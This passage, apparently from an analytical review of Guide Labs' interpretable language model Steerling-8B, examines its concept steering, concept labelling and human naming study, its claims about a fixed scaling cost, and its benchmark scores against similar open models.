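| Interpretation | Each concept's description matches what it stands for | Be understandable |
| Coverage | The concepts account for a large enough share of the output, and the explanation reports the rest | Reflect the model |

The designer decides how large a share is enough, so a model could meet the last condition and still have a large remainder. The conditions concern only causes inside the model, not causes in the world.

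The conditions don't require the model to answer follow-up questions either, although users can correct Steerling-8B by making a concept stronger or weaker, which is called steering. Steering adds the concept's numbers in earlier layers as well, so the exact split no longer predicts the result.

The company tested steering on 72 random concepts, and a language model graded the text from 0 to 2 for expressing the concept and for the quality of the writing. After the main training run, steering scored 1.07 for the concept and 0.97 for the writing, while asking for the concept in the prompt scored 0.91 and 1.59. Steering expressed the concept a little more strongly than prompting did, but the writing was much worse. For about a third of the concepts, steering had no effect at any strength. Further training that included steering raised its scores to 1.25 and 1.06.

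### Do people understand the concepts?

Radiologists labelled the concepts for the knee X-rays, but nobody could label more than a trillion tokens by hand, so Guide Labs had a language model write short tags for 44 million passages. A program grouped 14 million different tags by meaning and dropped the incoherent groups. A language model named the remaining groups, and the program merged near-duplicates. A smaller model then labelled all the training text with the resulting concepts. By a rough calculation, this last step took about 2% as much compute as training Steerling-8B.

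The company tested the library on people in two stages. Nine people first saw lists of words that were unusually common in passages with a given concept, without being told the concept's name. They found a recognisable idea in 55% of cases, were unsure in 27% and found the words incoherent in 17%.

Eight people then rated from 1 to 5 how well different names fitted the words for 34 of the concepts, without knowing where the names came from.

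| Source of the name | Average rating |
|---|---|
| The library | 3.98 |
| Another participant | 3.50 |
| A different concept with a similar name | 2.72 |
| A nearby concept in the library's subject classification | 2.08 |

The library's names are therefore at least as good as names that people wrote from the same words. But the study covered only 34 of over 33,000 concepts, and its participants never saw an explanation of Steerling-8B's output. It does not test whether someone with such an explanation could predict how the model would respond to a change, or notice when the model was wrong. Data scientists often failed at such tasks with the much simpler plots of additive models.

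A concept's name may also fit the training text but not how the model uses the concept. To check this, the company took the words that each concept makes more likely and had a language model rate how well they matched the concept's name. The average rating was 3.77 out of 5, which is reasonably good, but no people rated the matches.

### Is the cost fixed?

Guide Labs writes that interpretability adds a "small, fixed" offset to how performance grows with compute, and "not a scaling tax". To test this, it trained small models with and without the concept layer and measured their loss, which is lower when a model predicts text better. It did this both for models that write one token at a time and for models that fill in hidden tokens, like Steerling-8B. It then fitted the best loss at each level of compute C with the formula

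loss = a × C^(−b)

The coefficient a sets the level of the curve, and the exponent b sets how fast the loss falls as compute grows. A change in the exponent does not produce a fixed offset, although the company says the fixed offset is in the exponents. The table compares a hypothetical ordinary model with b = 0.060 to one with a 3% higher coefficient and one with an exponent of 0.050.

| Compute | Ordinary model's loss | Coefficient 3% higher | Exponent 0.050 |
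|---|---|---|---|
| Starting level | 3.00 | 3.09 | 3.00 |
| 1,000 times as much | 1.98 | 2.04 | 2.12 |
| 1,000,000 times as much | 1.31 | 1.35 | 1.50 |

With the higher coefficient, the loss is always 3% worse. With the lower exponent, it is 7% worse after the first thousandfold increase and 15% worse after the second. The model with the higher coefficient always needs about 1.6 times as much compute as the ordinary model to reach the same loss. The model with the lower exponent needs 4 times as much in the second row and 16 times as much in the third.

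In the company's results, adding the concept layer instead raised the exponent b, from 0.060 to 0.070 for models that write one token at a time and from 0.053 to 0.072 for those that fill in hidden tokens. If these figures were right, the loss in performance would shrink as compute grew and eventually become a gain.

Guide Labs does not believe this either. Every model had the same library, which made up about 89% of the smallest model. The company thinks this held the smallest models back and made the improvement in larger models look too steep. It could also hide a real loss of performance that grows with scale.

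Predictions from the fitted curves point to the same problem. The simple formula predicted a loss of 2.25 for Steerling-8B, but the actual loss was 2.72. A more flexible formula, which includes a minimum loss that no amount of compute can remove, predicted 2.61. But it put this minimum at 1.19 for models with concepts and 1.86 for models that write one token at a time. A concept layer should not make text more predictable than it is, so the formula is probably unreliable far beyond the data it was fitted to.

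The models with and without concept layers also overlap only over a tenfold range of compute. The company describes its experiments as covering three orders of magnitude, but this is true only if Steerling-8B is included, and it has no counterpart without a concept layer. Within the tenfold range, there is no sign that the penalty for adding a concept layer grows rapidly, but the experiments do not show that it is fixed.

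Guide Labs also reports that interpretability improves with scale. In its experiments, larger training runs produced models that detected concepts more accurately and relied less on the remainder, and the concepts matched their names better. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) warn in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the insides of neural networks, that the gap between what models can do and what people understand about them may widen as models grow. Guide Labs' results are encouraging for the concept layer, but they do not measure how well people understand the growing network behind it.

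### Steerling-8B against other models

Guide Labs compared Steerling-8B with six open models of similar size, trained with 2 to 16 times as much compute. The table gives each model's average score on seven tests of knowledge, common sense and mathematics.

| Model | Average score |
|---|---|
| LLaMA2 7B | 48.2% |
| DeepSeek 7B | 49.3% |
| **Steerling-8B** | **51.6%** |
| LLaMA3 8B | 60.0% |
| Gemma 1 7B | 60.4% |
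| LLaDA 8B | 61.8% |
| OLMo 2 7B | 67.3% |

The six other models average 57.8%, so Steerling-8B is about 6 percentage points behind, or 11% in relative terms. This is a good result for the compute it used, and it shows that a model with a concept layer can be useful. But the other models date from 2023 to early 2025 and are far behind today's best. The averages also leave out programming, where Steerling-8B solved only 8.5% of the problems on one standard test and 11% on another.

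This comparison also cannot show how much of the gap comes from interpretability. More compute would presumably have improved Steerling-8B. The company also found that it had hidden too many words late in the main training run, which damaged the model's knowledge, and had included too little mathematics and code. A second, shorter run repaired some of this. To isolate the effect of the concept layer, someone would have to train the same model on the same data without that layer.
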